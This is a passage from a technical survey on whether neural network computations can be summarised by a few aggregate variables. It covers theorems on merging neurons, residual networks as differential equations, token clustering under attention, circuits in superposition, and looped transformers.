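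Multiplying the constants of separate layers loosens the bound further. Suppose every odd layer doubles one coordinate and every even layer halves it, while the other coordinates stay the same. The odd layers have K = 2 and the even ones have K = 1, so the product over 32 layers is 65,536. But each pair of layers returns the state to where it started, so the constant for the whole network is 1. Kang and Gong's weighted sum can avoid this looseness because its weights depend on the combined effect of all the later layers, but those weights are hard to find for a large network.

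If the worst-case factor were 2 in every layer, the bound for η = 0.01 and 32 layers would be about 43 million. Measuring how much each layer stretches the differences that arise on real inputs would probably give a far smaller number, but that number would be an estimate for similar inputs rather than a guarantee.

### Theorems on merging neurons

The nearest existing theorems come from neural network verification, which tries to prove properties of networks. Verification is slow for large networks, so researchers merge or remove neurons and bound the resulting change in the output. They group neurons that behave alike. These neurons need not interact strongly, and in an ordinary feed-forward network, neurons in the same layer don't interact at all. The groups are therefore not blocks in Simon and Ando's sense, and the theorems require neither weak coupling nor settling.

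In some networks, neurons can be merged without changing the network's output. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) adapts bisimulation, a notion of equivalent behaviour from computer science. Two neurons in a layer are equivalent if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group of equivalent neurons in the previous layer. In one example, a neuron receives weights of 1 and 3 from a merged pair, and its neighbour receives weights of 2 and 2. The neurons in the pair always have the same value, so both later neurons receive four times that value and can be merged too.

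*Neural Networks Reduction via Lumping* (Ressi, Romanello and colleagues, 2022) identifies this condition with exact lumpability, which is related to the lumpability described earlier but concerns incoming rates instead of outgoing ones. The paper extends the condition to neurons whose incoming weights and biases are positive multiples of each other. This works for the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because tripling its input triples its output. So if one neuron's incoming weights and bias are three times another's, its value is always three times as large. The smaller network has the same output as the original on every input, without retraining.

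Exact matches are uncommon, so Prabhakar also allows biases and total incoming weights to differ by up to δ within a group. The choice of groups is then no longer unique. A neuron may be close enough to merge with either of two others that are too far apart to merge with each other. With the correction of an apparent misprint, the bound on the output error after k layers is

b((2a)^k − 1)/(2a − 1)

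Here b is proportional to δ. For common activation functions, a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight in the network. The bound has the same form as the one for blocks, with 2a in place of K. If each layer has 100 neurons and the largest weight is 0.1, then a is 10 and the bound after four layers is 8,421 times b. Prabhakar reports no experiments.

Another approach compares the neurons' values instead of their weights. Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, run a network on a set of inputs and cluster the neurons in each layer that have similar values across the set. One neuron stands for each cluster and takes over the outgoing weights of the others. The error obeys

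|err(l+1)| ≤ |W(l) err(l)| + ε(l+1)

where W(l) is the matrix of weights leaving layer l, and ε(l+1) contains the distances between the neurons in the next layer and their representatives. Each layer passes on the old error through its weights and adds a new one, as in the bound for blocks. The guarantee covers only the chosen inputs.

In networks that recognise handwritten digits, the method could remove 15.5 percent of the neurons from the smallest tested (3 hidden layers of 100 neurons) and 61.7 percent from the largest (6 hidden layers of 1,000), with accuracy falling by at most one percentage point. In another test, which let accuracy fall to about 95 percent, layers 4 to 6 shrank to around 30 neurons each, whether they had started with 50 or 500. That suggests a good deal of redundancy, although 30 neurons per layer is still far more than the handful of variables in a typical causal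 model.

Ashok and colleagues tried to transfer proofs from the smaller network to the original, and their results show how abruptly a guarantee can fail. A verification tool had proved that the original network, with 6 layers of 300 neurons, kept its answer under small changes to 197 of 200 images. After they removed 14.7 percent of the neurons, they could still transfer the proof for 195 images. At 18.1 percent, the number fell to 63, and at 19.4 percent to zero. The transfers failed because the bounds linking the smaller network to the original had become too coarse. The smaller network was still almost as robust, since the tool could verify it directly for 196 images.

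Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, replace a neuron with a weighted combination of several others in the same layer. If every replacement is within ε of the original value on a set of inputs, the output error for a network with L layers is at most

b(a^(L−1) − 1)/(a − 1)

Here b is proportional to ε, and a depends mainly on the size of the weights. Unlike Prabhakar's b, this bound does not contain the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, which is hard to compute.

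They tested networks with up to 11 hidden layers of 100 neurons on digits and up to 3 hidden layers of 2,500 neurons on small colour photographs. In digit networks with four layers of at least 400 neurons, they removed 80 percent of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, while their own implementation of Prabhakar's method removed 55 percent. Accuracy after a given reduction rose slightly as they added layers, although the bound grows with depth whenever a is above 1. They report that the actual error was "dramatically smaller than the worst-case bounds" and that no theory yet explains this. None of these networks used attention, so we can't infer from them how large this gap would be in a transformer.

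One can also bound the difference between two networks without multiplying layer constants. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) combines the original network and the smaller one into a single network whose output is the difference between theirs, then computes which outputs the combined network can reach from a given set of inputs. The paper applies this method to aircraft collision avoidance networks, which Ashok and colleagues describe as having only 6 layers of 50 neurons.

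More recent work often carries the error through the network as an interval. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges neurons with similar behaviour so that the smaller network outputs a range containing the original output. The smaller network is used to find input features that guarantee a classification when held fixed. In the paper's toy example, fixing two of three inputs keeps one class's score between 46 and 55 and the other's between 15 and 22, so the classification can't change. If the ranges overlap, the test is inconclusive, and the method restores some of the merged neurons and repeats the test.

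*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses similar intervals to transfer proofs from a merged network to the original. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces each activation function with a simpler one made of straight pieces, and bounds the output error by a weighted sum of the units' errors, much like Kang and Gong's sum over parts.

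These theorems concern ordinary runs of a network, but a causal abstraction must also hold under interventions. Exact merging does if each intervention replaces the values of a whole group with values from another run. The group's neurons are equal in both runs, so they remain equal after the swap, and the smaller network gives the same output under the matching swap. Prabhakar doesn't discuss interventions, but the approximate version should extend to them in the same way, because its layer-by-layer error bound holds for any state in which the neurons of each group have nearly equal values, including a state produced by an intervention.

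The bounds based on observed values are harder to extend to interchange interventions, which can combine parts of two runs into a state that no test input produces. Neurons in later layers that had similar values on every test input may then take different values, and the measured ε would no longer bound the error.

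## Mathematical models that treat depth as time

The error bounds for a fixed number of layers hold no matter how one layer's weights relate to the next layer's. Other researchers replace the layer index with continuous time so they can use the theory of differential equations. Some of them have derived separate fast and slow stages in simplified transformers, although the architecture alone doesn't guarantee such stages.

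### Residual networks as discretised differential equations

A differential equation dx/ds = φ(x, s) gives the velocity of a state x at each time s. Euler's method solves it approximately by moving for a short time at the current velocity, working out the new velocity, and repeating. With N steps between s = 0 and s = 1, this gives

x(n+1) = x(n) + (1/N) φ(x(n), n/N)

This is the residual update, with φ/N as the layer's contribution. If this interpretation is right, a deeper network takes smaller steps along the same path.

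The formula alone doesn't establish this, because some φ fits any residual network. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, bounded the distance between the network's states and the true solution. If φ has Lipschitz constant K, the distance is at most

C(e^K − 1)/(2KN)

where C is the largest acceleration, meaning how fast the velocity can change as the state and the weights change. Dividing by N seems to make the error vanish in deep networks. But if neighbouring layers have unrelated weights, the velocity changes by a fixed amount in a time of 1/N, so C grows in proportion to N and cancels the gain.

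In one example, each of a network's N layers has a single weight, alternately −1 and 1, and adds the square of that weight divided by N, so the layers together add 1. In the matching differential equation, the weight moves linearly back and forth between −1 and 1, so its square averages 1/3 and the total is 1/3. The difference between the two totals is 2/3 however many layers the network has.

The limit therefore requires updates of size 1/N and weights in neighbouring layers that differ by about 1/N. Sander and colleagues proved that training preserves this similarity in networks with linear layers if the weights start similar and the initial loss is small. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to nonlinear networks with smooth activation functions.

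Most networks start with independent random weights in each layer. According to *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026), transformers that start this way do not approach a finite-width model as depth grows, so the paper takes the width to infinity as well. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) bounds the distance between a residual network and such an infinitely wide model. For L layers of hidden width M, the bound has terms of order 1/L and 1/√(ML). The effects of independent weights can therefore average out over many layers, even when each layer is narrow. For transformers whose weights have no limiting path, *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) shows only that they stay close to a differential equation that changes with the number of layers.

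### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

Marion and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and judged by eye whether the trained weights varied smoothly with depth. With the smooth activation function GELU, starting every layer from the same weights led to smooth trained weights and a test accuracy of 79.9 percent. Starting the layers from independent weights led to irregular trained weights and an accuracy of 85.7 percent. With ReLU, the trained weights were irregular in both cases, and accuracy was about 88 percent. The most accurate networks had irregular weights and were therefore not discretised differential equations.

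Step size is a separate difficulty. Sander and colleagues tried to save memory during training by running the Euler steps backwards to reconstruct earlier states from later ones. This failed in a 23-block stage of a standard image network trained on ImageNet. The reconstruction error depends on the size of the steps, not on whether neighbouring weights are similar, so the steps were probably too large with only 23 blocks.

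*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for language models. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, each middle layer turns the state by a similar angle, roughly 0.45 radians, for 99.6 percent of tokens. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/depth, as it would if deeper networks took finer steps. But the updates of neighbouring layers point in largely unrelated directions, which would not happen if the state followed a smooth path.

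Liu and colleagues also trained small residual networks without attention to imitate deeper ones. The part of the loss due to limited depth eventually fell as 1/depth³ when the deeper network followed smooth dynamics, but fell as 1/depth when its layers had unrelated weights. A fit to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, much closer to 1 than to 3. The researchers conclude that most layers probably do similar work and reduce error by averaging, though they can't exclude other mechanisms that would produce the same pattern.

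There is some evidence of regularity across depth. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which a linear function maps one layer's states almost exactly to the next layer's, and fits such functions to find the dominant directions of change. But a good linear fit is weak evidence of simple dynamics, because when each layer adds only a small update, the identity map already fits well, whatever the update does.

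The lack of a smooth path matters for the theorems on attention below, because they concern differential equations with the same weights at every depth.

### Tokens as interacting particles

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), treat each token as a particle moving on a sphere. Token i has a position x_i of length 1, and the product x_i·x_j is 1 for two tokens in the same place, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Attention gives token j the weight

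a_ij = exp(β x_i·x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i·x_k)

and token i moves along the sphere towards the weighted average Σ_j a_ij x_j. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly a token favours others like itself. The model has no feed-forward layers (MLPs), and every layer has the same weights.

Tokens attract one another, so in three or more dimensions almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at one point. This end state would be useless in a language model because every position would hold the same vector. For large β, however, the collapse can be very slow, and simulations show a long phase with several clusters.

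Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that this phase exists. Suppose that n tokens start in several small, well-separated caps on the sphere. A token x belongs to a cap with centre w if x·w is at least 1 − ε. Let α be the largest product between points in two different caps, after enlarging each cap by doubling ε. The theorem requires

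1 − α − 8ε − (1/β) log(2n²/ε) > 0

and, as β grows, this quantity must not shrink to zero. There are then two times, T1 and T2, with

T1 ≤ 2n e^(8εβ) + e n λ β²/(β − 1)

T2 ≥ (ε/n) e^((1−α)β)

where λ is a constant that must be somewhat smaller than 1 − α. No token leaves its enlarged cap before T2. Between T1 and T2, the squared distance between any two tokens in the same cap is at most 2e^(−λβ).

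This closely resembles the first two of Simon and Ando's stages, in which blocks settle internally and then stay settled while the flow between them is still negligible. Here the blocks are clusters of tokens, and each cluster's position is the aggregate variable. A large β produces both the weak coupling and the time-scale separation. If β is 15 and the clusters are perpendicular, a token's weight on a token in another cluster is about 3 ten-millionths of its weight on one in its own cluster. Unlike the rooms in a building, these blocks can differ from one prompt to the next.

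*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes the later stages using an energy that rises as tokens gather. The energy stays almost constant while the clusters are separate and jumps whenever two merge. During each plateau, the tokens stay near a set of clustered arrangements where all movement is slow. This set acts as a slow manifold, a surface that a system reaches quickly and then drifts along.

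### How many layers the clusters need

The table gives times from a simulation by Geshkovski and colleagues and from their theorem. The theorem's row assumes α = 0, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.5.

| Case | Clusters form | Clusters last |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem, 5 tokens, β = 15 | by 142 at the latest | until at least 6,538 |
| Simulation, 5 tokens, β = 4 | at about 9 | until about 356 |

Real language models have between 6 and about 100 layers (Farid, 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*). If each layer adds its attention output at full size, one layer corresponds to one unit of time. The simulated clusters would then form by about the ninth layer and persist past the last layer of any real network. A forward pass would end during the short-run equilibrium, and one variable per cluster would be enough to describe most of the pass.

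The answer changes if each layer takes a smaller step. The simulation used steps of 0.1, so it needed about 90 steps to form the clusters. At that step size, a network with 32 layers would stop well before its tokens had settled. Adding layers might not help, because if deeper networks make proportionally smaller updates, as Liu and colleagues found in the Pythia models, they may cover about the same amount of model time in finer steps.

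The theorem gives no guarantee at realistic sizes, because its upper bound on T1 is always more than 2n. At one unit of time per layer, it can't guarantee clusters within 100 layers for a prompt of 50 or more tokens. Geshkovski and colleagues believe their estimate of T1 is looser than necessary. The simulation is also outside the theorem's range, because no ε satisfies the separation condition with five tokens and β = 4. Clusters still form there, but their timing is known only from simulation.

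Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, studied very long inputs, with β growing slowly as the number of tokens increases. They identify three phases:

1. Alignment takes a time of order 1. The tokens collapse onto a subspace set by the attention weights, and to a first approximation each moves independently of the others.
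2. The heat phase takes a time of order β. Depending on the sign of the weights, the tokens gather into clusters or spread out.
3. Pairing takes a time that grows exponentially with β. The closest two clusters merge first.

With β = 30 and the closest clusters 60 degrees apart, these times are of order 1, 30 and 3 million. Pairing would therefore never matter in a real forward pass, but the heat phase might take up much of it. The alignment result allows fairly general attention weights, but the results for the later phases require restrictive ones, and Bruno and colleagues have not rigorously joined the phases. They also omit MLPs and use the same weights in every layer.

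### What changes when the assumptions are relaxed

*Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) uses random value matrices in each layer, which determine what attention adds to the stream. This is closer to the state of a network at the start of training. Two tokens no longer have to end at the same point, and under some conditions they settle at opposite points with positive probability.

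Trained MLPs can also undo the clustering. In the model of *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026), the tokens cluster early and stay clustered through most of the middle layers, but in the last layers the MLPs can move them out of the clustered state in a direction that reduces the loss. One variable per cluster could then describe the middle of the network but fail near the output.

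Slow stages can occur even when attention weights change. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) compares a token to a ball on a hill whose summit moves, and finds that attention that varies over time can produce metastable arrangements. Other weights can prevent tokens from ever settling. Bruno and colleagues give an example in which tokens circle the sphere forever, and *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) proves that recurrent motion is possible when its conditions for simpler behaviour fail. That paper conjectures that clusters could still persist for a long time near unstable repeating or chaotic patterns.

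### Stretching and shrinking in trained models

Lyapunov exponents measure how fast small differences between two runs of a system grow or shrink. A positive exponent means the differences grow exponentially. The standard definition takes a limit over infinite time, so Farid uses a version for a finite number of layers. If a difference grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer, the exponent is log 1.1, or about 0.095.

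Farid found that training makes each layer of the Pythia models stretch perturbations more, while the directions that consecutive layers stretch become less aligned. The greater stretching raises the worst-case error bound for weakly coupled blocks, but the bound also becomes looser, because a perturbation that one layer stretches strongly is less likely to lie in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

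*Transformer Dynamics* (2025), by contrast, reports that the residual stream state of Llama 3.1 8B returned almost immediately to near its original position after a perturbation. The two findings are compatible, since a network can stretch some differences and shrink others. But the return was measured in a low-dimensional projection of the stream, which would hide any difference that persisted in other directions. The result also concerns the whole state at a token position, whereas aggregation requires differences within a block to shrink while the block's aggregate persists.

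Some interpretability tools are biased towards finding slow variables. The Jacobian lens, for example, uses derivatives to trace how a state at one layer affects the last layer. Under the assumptions of *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), it averages out fast dynamics and favours responses that vary slowly from one token position to the next. Finding such responses with this lens is therefore only weak evidence that they dominate the network's computation.

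### Attention matrices as Markov chains

The particle model derives clusters from assumed weights, whereas *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* studies trained image models. It treats their attention weights as the transition probabilities of a random walk between tokens. Tokens in a metastable group mostly attend to one another, and the second-largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix indicates how strong the grouping is. This eigenvalue is close to 1 when the starting group still affects the walk's likely position after many steps, and it is usually very small when the transition probabilities are random.

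The paper tests these groups by using them to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet images. It takes attention from FLUX-Schnell, an image generator, gives more weight to heads with a large second eigenvalue, and follows the walk for two steps. Average precision was 94.3 percent, compared with 90.5 for the best earlier method, but overlap with the true regions was slightly lower (70.2 against 71.0). The groups therefore correspond to meaningful parts of an image. The experiment didn't measure whether one variable per group predicts what later layers do.

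A closer model of the forward pass would multiply the attention matrices of successive layers, as some earlier explainability studies did. Those studies averaged each matrix with the identity to account for the residual stream. Averaging leaves the final distribution unchanged but slows the approach to it, because an eigenvalue λ becomes (1 + λ)/2. For example, a pattern with eigenvalue 0.2 falls below 1 percent of its initial size in three steps, but averaging raises the eigenvalue to 0.6, and the pattern then takes ten steps. The product still omits the MLPs and how attention transforms the vectors it moves.

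The method also transfers poorly to most language models. Their causal mask forces the first position to attend only to itself, so a random walk under a fixed attention matrix eventually ends there, and its final distribution carries no information about the rest of the text. Within one layer, the mask also rules out mutual influence between positions, which is what makes a group of variables a block in Simon and Ando's examples.

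### The telephone theorem

John Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* gives a definition of slow variables that doesn't require an equilibrium or the same rule at every step. It is named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line and garble it on the way. Let M0 be the original message and M1, M2 and so on the later versions, each depending only on the one before. The mutual information between M0 and Mn is the number of bits that Mn reveals about the original. It can't rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it must approach a limit.

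*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states the result for variables with finitely many values. If M1 and M2 carry the same amount of information about M0, then any values of M1 and M2 that can occur together imply the same probabilities for M0. Both variables therefore determine the same summary of M0. Wentworth concludes that only information in such perfectly conserved quantities survives over a long distance. In a network, M0 would be the input, the later variables would be the states after each layer, and the slow variables would be the quantities that every layer passes on intact.

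A critical comment, *Uncharitable Summary*, describes the mathematics as "pretty tautological": information survives if it is conserved, and a finite quantity can't keep shrinking by a fixed amount. Neural networks raise a further difficulty because their layers are deterministic, so a layer loses information only if it maps different states to the same state. A residual layer whose update has a Lipschitz constant below 1 never does this, so in exact arithmetic a stack of such layers conserves all information about the input, and the theorem doesn't single out any variable as slow. The theorem becomes informative only with noise, limited precision or a restriction on which features later layers can read.

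A more basic objection is that networks have finite depth. Information may approach its limit without ever reaching it, so no layer need conserve it exactly. For L layers, it follows only that at least one loses no more than 1/L of the original information, and the theorem doesn't identify which one. For a 100-bit message and 32 layers, that bound is about 3 bits.

If the four starting states of the four-state Markov chain are equally likely, the starting state carries two bits of information, one for the block and one for the position inside it. Almost all the information about position is lost after three steps. After 32 steps, about 0.43 bits remain, nearly all of it about the block, and after 1,000 steps practically nothing is left. The theorem's infinite limit discards the block along with the position, although the block is the variable that matters at the depth of a real network. A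 definition suited to a forward pass would have to rank variables by how quickly information about them is lost, as the eigenvalues do for this chain.

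## Networks designed to have weakly coupled or fast and slow parts

Researchers have to find the blocks in an ordinary trained network before they can measure the coupling between them. In some other networks, the blocks are known because the designers built them in. These networks show what weak coupling and fast settling can achieve, but not whether ordinary training produces either property.

### Subnetworks of a Hopfield network

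A Hopfield network stores patterns in neurons that each take the value +1 or −1. Each neuron adds up the values of the others, weighted by its connections to them, and flips if its own value and the total have opposite signs. Every flip lowers a quantity called the energy, and the number of possible states is finite, so the network eventually stops changing. Unlike a forward pass, it uses the same connections at every step and runs until it settles.

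Litinskii, in *On the problem of neural network decomposition into some subnets*, asks how to divide a network that stores patterns into weakly coupled subnetworks. The connection between two neurons equals the number of stored patterns in which they have the same value, minus the number in which they differ. Suppose four neurons store the patterns (+, +, +, +) and (+, +, −, −). The first two neurons agree in both patterns, so their connection is 2, and so is the connection between the last two. Each of the first two neurons agrees with each of the last two in one pattern and differs in the other, so the connections between the two pairs are 0. If the neurons in a pair disagree, whichever updates first flips to match the other, and a single sign then describes both.

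With small links between them, the pairs would still behave exactly as if they were independent. Each neuron receives an input of size 2 from its partner, so inputs from outside the pair that total less than 2 cannot change the sign of the sum. In a linear system, by contrast, even a tiny coupling has some effect.

To find the blocks in a larger network, Litinskii gives each neuron a vector that lists its values in the stored patterns. Within each block, Litinskii adds or subtracts these vectors to make the result as long as possible, which gives the block's lowest-energy state. The best division has the largest sum of these lengths. In the four-neuron example, the sum is 4 for one block, 5.66 for two and still 5.66 for four. More blocks never lower the best sum, so Litinskii proposes stopping when further division barely increases it.

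A Hopfield block can settle into more than one equilibrium, so its aggregate variable has to record which one it reached. Litinskii's initial model drops the connections between blocks, and the paper contains no experiments and no bound on the resulting error.

### Many small networks inside a large one

Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* describes how to pack many small networks, or circuits, into a large network with too few neurons to give each circuit its own. This works only if few circuits are active on any one input. The original calculation for several layers was wrong because errors grew too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects it with a slightly different construction.

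The corrected version has T circuits, each with d neurons per layer, inside a network with D neurons per layer, where D is less than Td. At most z circuits are active at once, and the neurons of an inactive circuit should all be zero. Neither the circuits nor the large network has attention or a residual stream. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto S neurons of the large network and recovers its value by averaging them. Two neurons from different circuits share at most one of these copies, so one active circuit can disturb another's values by at most 1/S of its own.

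The coupling between any two circuits is therefore weak, but there are many circuits. Cross-talk builds up in two steps:

1. Active circuits leak into inactive ones through shared neurons. This gives each inactive circuit a typical error of order √(zd/D).
2. In the next layer, the weights of the inactive circuits act on the leaked values and pass the result back to the active circuits. Because the weights of all T circuits are always present, this multiplies the error by about √(Td/D).

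The product of these two factors is the error that one layer adds to an active circuit. From layer 2 onwards, the accumulated error at layer l is of order

√((l − 1) z T d²/D²)

The calculation treats the errors added at different layers as independent, so their squares add, and taking four times as many steps only doubles the error. The earlier layer-by-layer bound grew in proportion to depth even with K = 1, because it also covers the case where all the errors point in the same direction.

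Without some way to suppress noise, errors would be multiplied by √(Td/D) again at every layer. This factor is greater than 1 whenever the circuits' total number of neurons exceeds the network's width. With 557 circuits of 4 neurons each in a network of width 1,000, it is about 1.5, so errors would grow more than sevenfold over five layers.

ReLU prevents this because it returns zero for every negative input. The construction requires neurons in inactive circuits to stay at zero even if their inputs contain a little noise, so noise can pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using. This is a selective form of contraction, since it erases small disturbances in inactive circuits and leaves the signals in active ones unchanged. Errors in active circuits still accumulate.

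For every circuit to work on every input, the number of circuits can be at most about

T_max = Õ(D²/(z²d²))

where the tilde means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors. Doubling the width of the network allows about four times as many circuits, in line with its number of weights. Storing features without computing on them is much cheaper, and the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

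### A test with hand-set weights

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the construction with D = 1,000, d = 4 and T = 557. If every circuit had its own neurons, only 250 would fit. Each circuit contains a two-dimensional arrow, which it turns by a fixed angle at every layer, and an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not. The indicator passes through a step function at each layer:

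α(l+1) = ReLU(2α(l) − 0.5) − ReLU(2α(l) − 1.5)

This returns 0 for any value up to 0.25 and 1 for any value of 0.75 or more, so a single layer removes any error of less than 0.25. The values 0 and 1 act as equilibria, and the indicator settles at one of them within a forward pass of fixed length. The arrow's errors remain because it can point in any direction and so has no such values to return to.

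With one active circuit, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first four of five rotations, and all 557 circuits did so for the first two. With two active circuits, all 557 did so only for the first rotation. With three, at least one circuit failed to do so even for the first rotation.

The errors also grew faster than the theory predicts. For one active circuit, the adapted error formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 at the fifth rotation. In the test, the error was at least 1, which is no better than guessing. The leaked signals had become large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off. These neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons. The post calls this runaway process a "seizure".

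According to one of the post's writers, the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For the network in the test, this means fewer than 250 circuits, few enough that each could have had its own neurons. The limit grows with the square of the width, so if the same threshold held in a network ten times as wide, about 25,000 circuits would fit, ten times as many as with separate neurons. The construction is therefore of little use in small networks but may be more useful in large ones.

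Extra layers can remove errors before they spread. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use such layers to let a network of width D imitate logical circuits of width about D^1.5 and any depth that is polynomial in D. Values in a logical circuit are only true or false, so the extra layers can round a slightly wrong value back to the correct one. *Rotations in Superposition* notes that this kind of correction would work for the arrows only if their angles were limited to a discrete set. Discrete aggregate variables are therefore easier to protect from cross-talk in a forward pass than continuous ones.

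There is a little evidence that training finds similar solutions. *Circuits in Superposition 2* mentions preliminary experiments in which small trained networks confined each circuit to a small share of the neurons when the inputs were noisy, but not when they were clean.

### Networks trained to have separate clusters

Instead of setting weights by hand, a designer can reward weak coupling during training. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into k clusters and define its clusterability as

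C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

C is 1 if no weight links different clusters, and about 1/k if the k clusters are random. Ordinary training produced strongly coupled clusters by this measure. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers' clustering algorithm found a division into two clusters with C = 0.6, slightly above the random value of 0.5. The algorithm may have missed a better division, because searching through all of them is impractical.

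They then trained networks to minimise the usual loss minus λC, with λ = 40 and four clusters chosen arbitrarily in advance. They applied this to small networks for recognising digits and photographs, a one-layer transformer for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), and the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the λC term covered only the input and output matrices of the MLPs.

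The effect on performance varied. The modular addition transformer solved its task completely with every component fully clustered, and the clustered CIFAR-10 network was more than 95 percent accurate on every label. But Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, did worse with the penalty than without it.

Clustering also made circuits smaller. For each CIFAR-10 label, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to the answer and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the unclustered network had 61.25 percent more parameters on average than those in the clustered network. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters linked different clusters, so removing those links could not account for the difference. Training must have reorganised the circuits themselves.

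Networks with smaller circuits did not have more specialised clusters. In the CIFAR-10 networks, clusters specialised in particular labels with or without the penalty, and in Gemma they hardly specialised in either case. For 80 percent of the samples in the clustered GPT-2, no single cluster in the tested layer was enough to produce the right answer. Clusters that exchange little information within a layer can still all be necessary for the output, because later layers combine their results.

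C can also make the coupling between clusters look weaker than it is. Because C uses squared weights, with four equal clusters and C = 0.99, the links between clusters still have about 6 percent of the root-mean-square strength of those within them. C is also an average, so it could miss a few strong links that would show up in the maximum coupling used in Courtois's analysis. The penalty treats each weight matrix separately. To make blocks that persist across several layers, a designer would also have to match the clusters from one matrix to the next, which Golechha and colleagues describe as a possible extension. They did not test whether one variable could stand for a cluster.

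### Looped transformers

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, applies the same group of layers several times during one forward pass. This restores the constant rule that Simon and Ando assumed, since every repetition updates the state in the same way. It also allows extra repetitions if the state has not settled.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) trained one such language model at scale. It reports that the model converges at a speed that depends on the context and is path independent, meaning its final state depends little on where the loop started. Path independence is better evidence of contraction than small steps alone, because two runs can both stop moving but end in different states.

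Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, measured the steps directly in a 12-layer model similar to GPT-2, which they trained with three loops, one around layer 4, one around layers 5 and 6, and one around layer 7. Within a loop, the steps typically shrank quickly over 5 to 10 repetitions. The jump from the end of one loop to the start of the next was much larger than the average step inside the loop. They conclude that loops make small refinements while the state drifts slowly from one group of layers to the next.

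In the looped model, the whole state takes several small steps and then a large one, so the "slow" drift is the fastest movement per step. In the Simon–Ando theorem's time-scale separation, by contrast, fast and slow variables exist side by side. The ratio of the large step to the average small step also depends on how long the loop runs. If each small step is half the size of the one before, going from four repetitions to eight nearly halves the average small step, so the ratio nearly doubles even if the large step stays the same.

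The loops did not settle completely either. Pappone and colleagues describe a spiral in which the steps level off at a small size but keep changing direction. This remaining motion seems to matter little for the output. Loosening the rule that stops a loop once consecutive steps are nearly the same cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and hardly changed the quality of the predictions. All these measurements come from one small model and are averages over tokens.

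In other looped models, the state's continuing motion may be part of the computation. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) cites several studies in which the state orbits, drifts or cycles instead of approaching a fixed point. It also examines the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, which repeats its layers until the state converges. A slow oscillation delays this convergence, but suppressing it before the answer had stabilised made the model perform worse. A description that applied only after the oscillation died down would miss this part of the model's reasoning.

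In Simon and Ando's four stages, using one variable per block becomes useful once each block has settled internally. The whole state comes to rest only in the last stage, so a loop that settles completely may not provide the equilibrium that aggregation needs. To detect the earlier stage, researchers would have to divide the state into blocks and measure how quickly each one settles, which none of these studies does.

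### Fast and slow modules in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has such a division built in. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, designed it for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples per task. It has two modules, each a small transformer with its own state:

fast state ← f(fast state, slow state, input), at every step

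slow state ← g(slow state, fast state), once at the end of each cycle

The slow state therefore stays fixed while the fast module runs. Wang and colleagues argue that the fast module reaches a local equilibrium in each cycle, and that the slow module's update then moves it towards a new one. This would match Schlicht's moving equilibrium, in which the fast variables follow values set by the slow ones. The separation comes from the schedule and does not require weak coupling, since each module receives the other's full state.

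The schedule keeps the slow state fixed until the cycle ends, but it does not guarantee that the fast state settles by then. Even if each fast update halved the remaining difference from equilibrium, a quarter of the original difference would be left after two updates. Wang and colleagues plot the size of the updates and report that the fast module repeatedly converges, with a spike in update size whenever the slow state changes.

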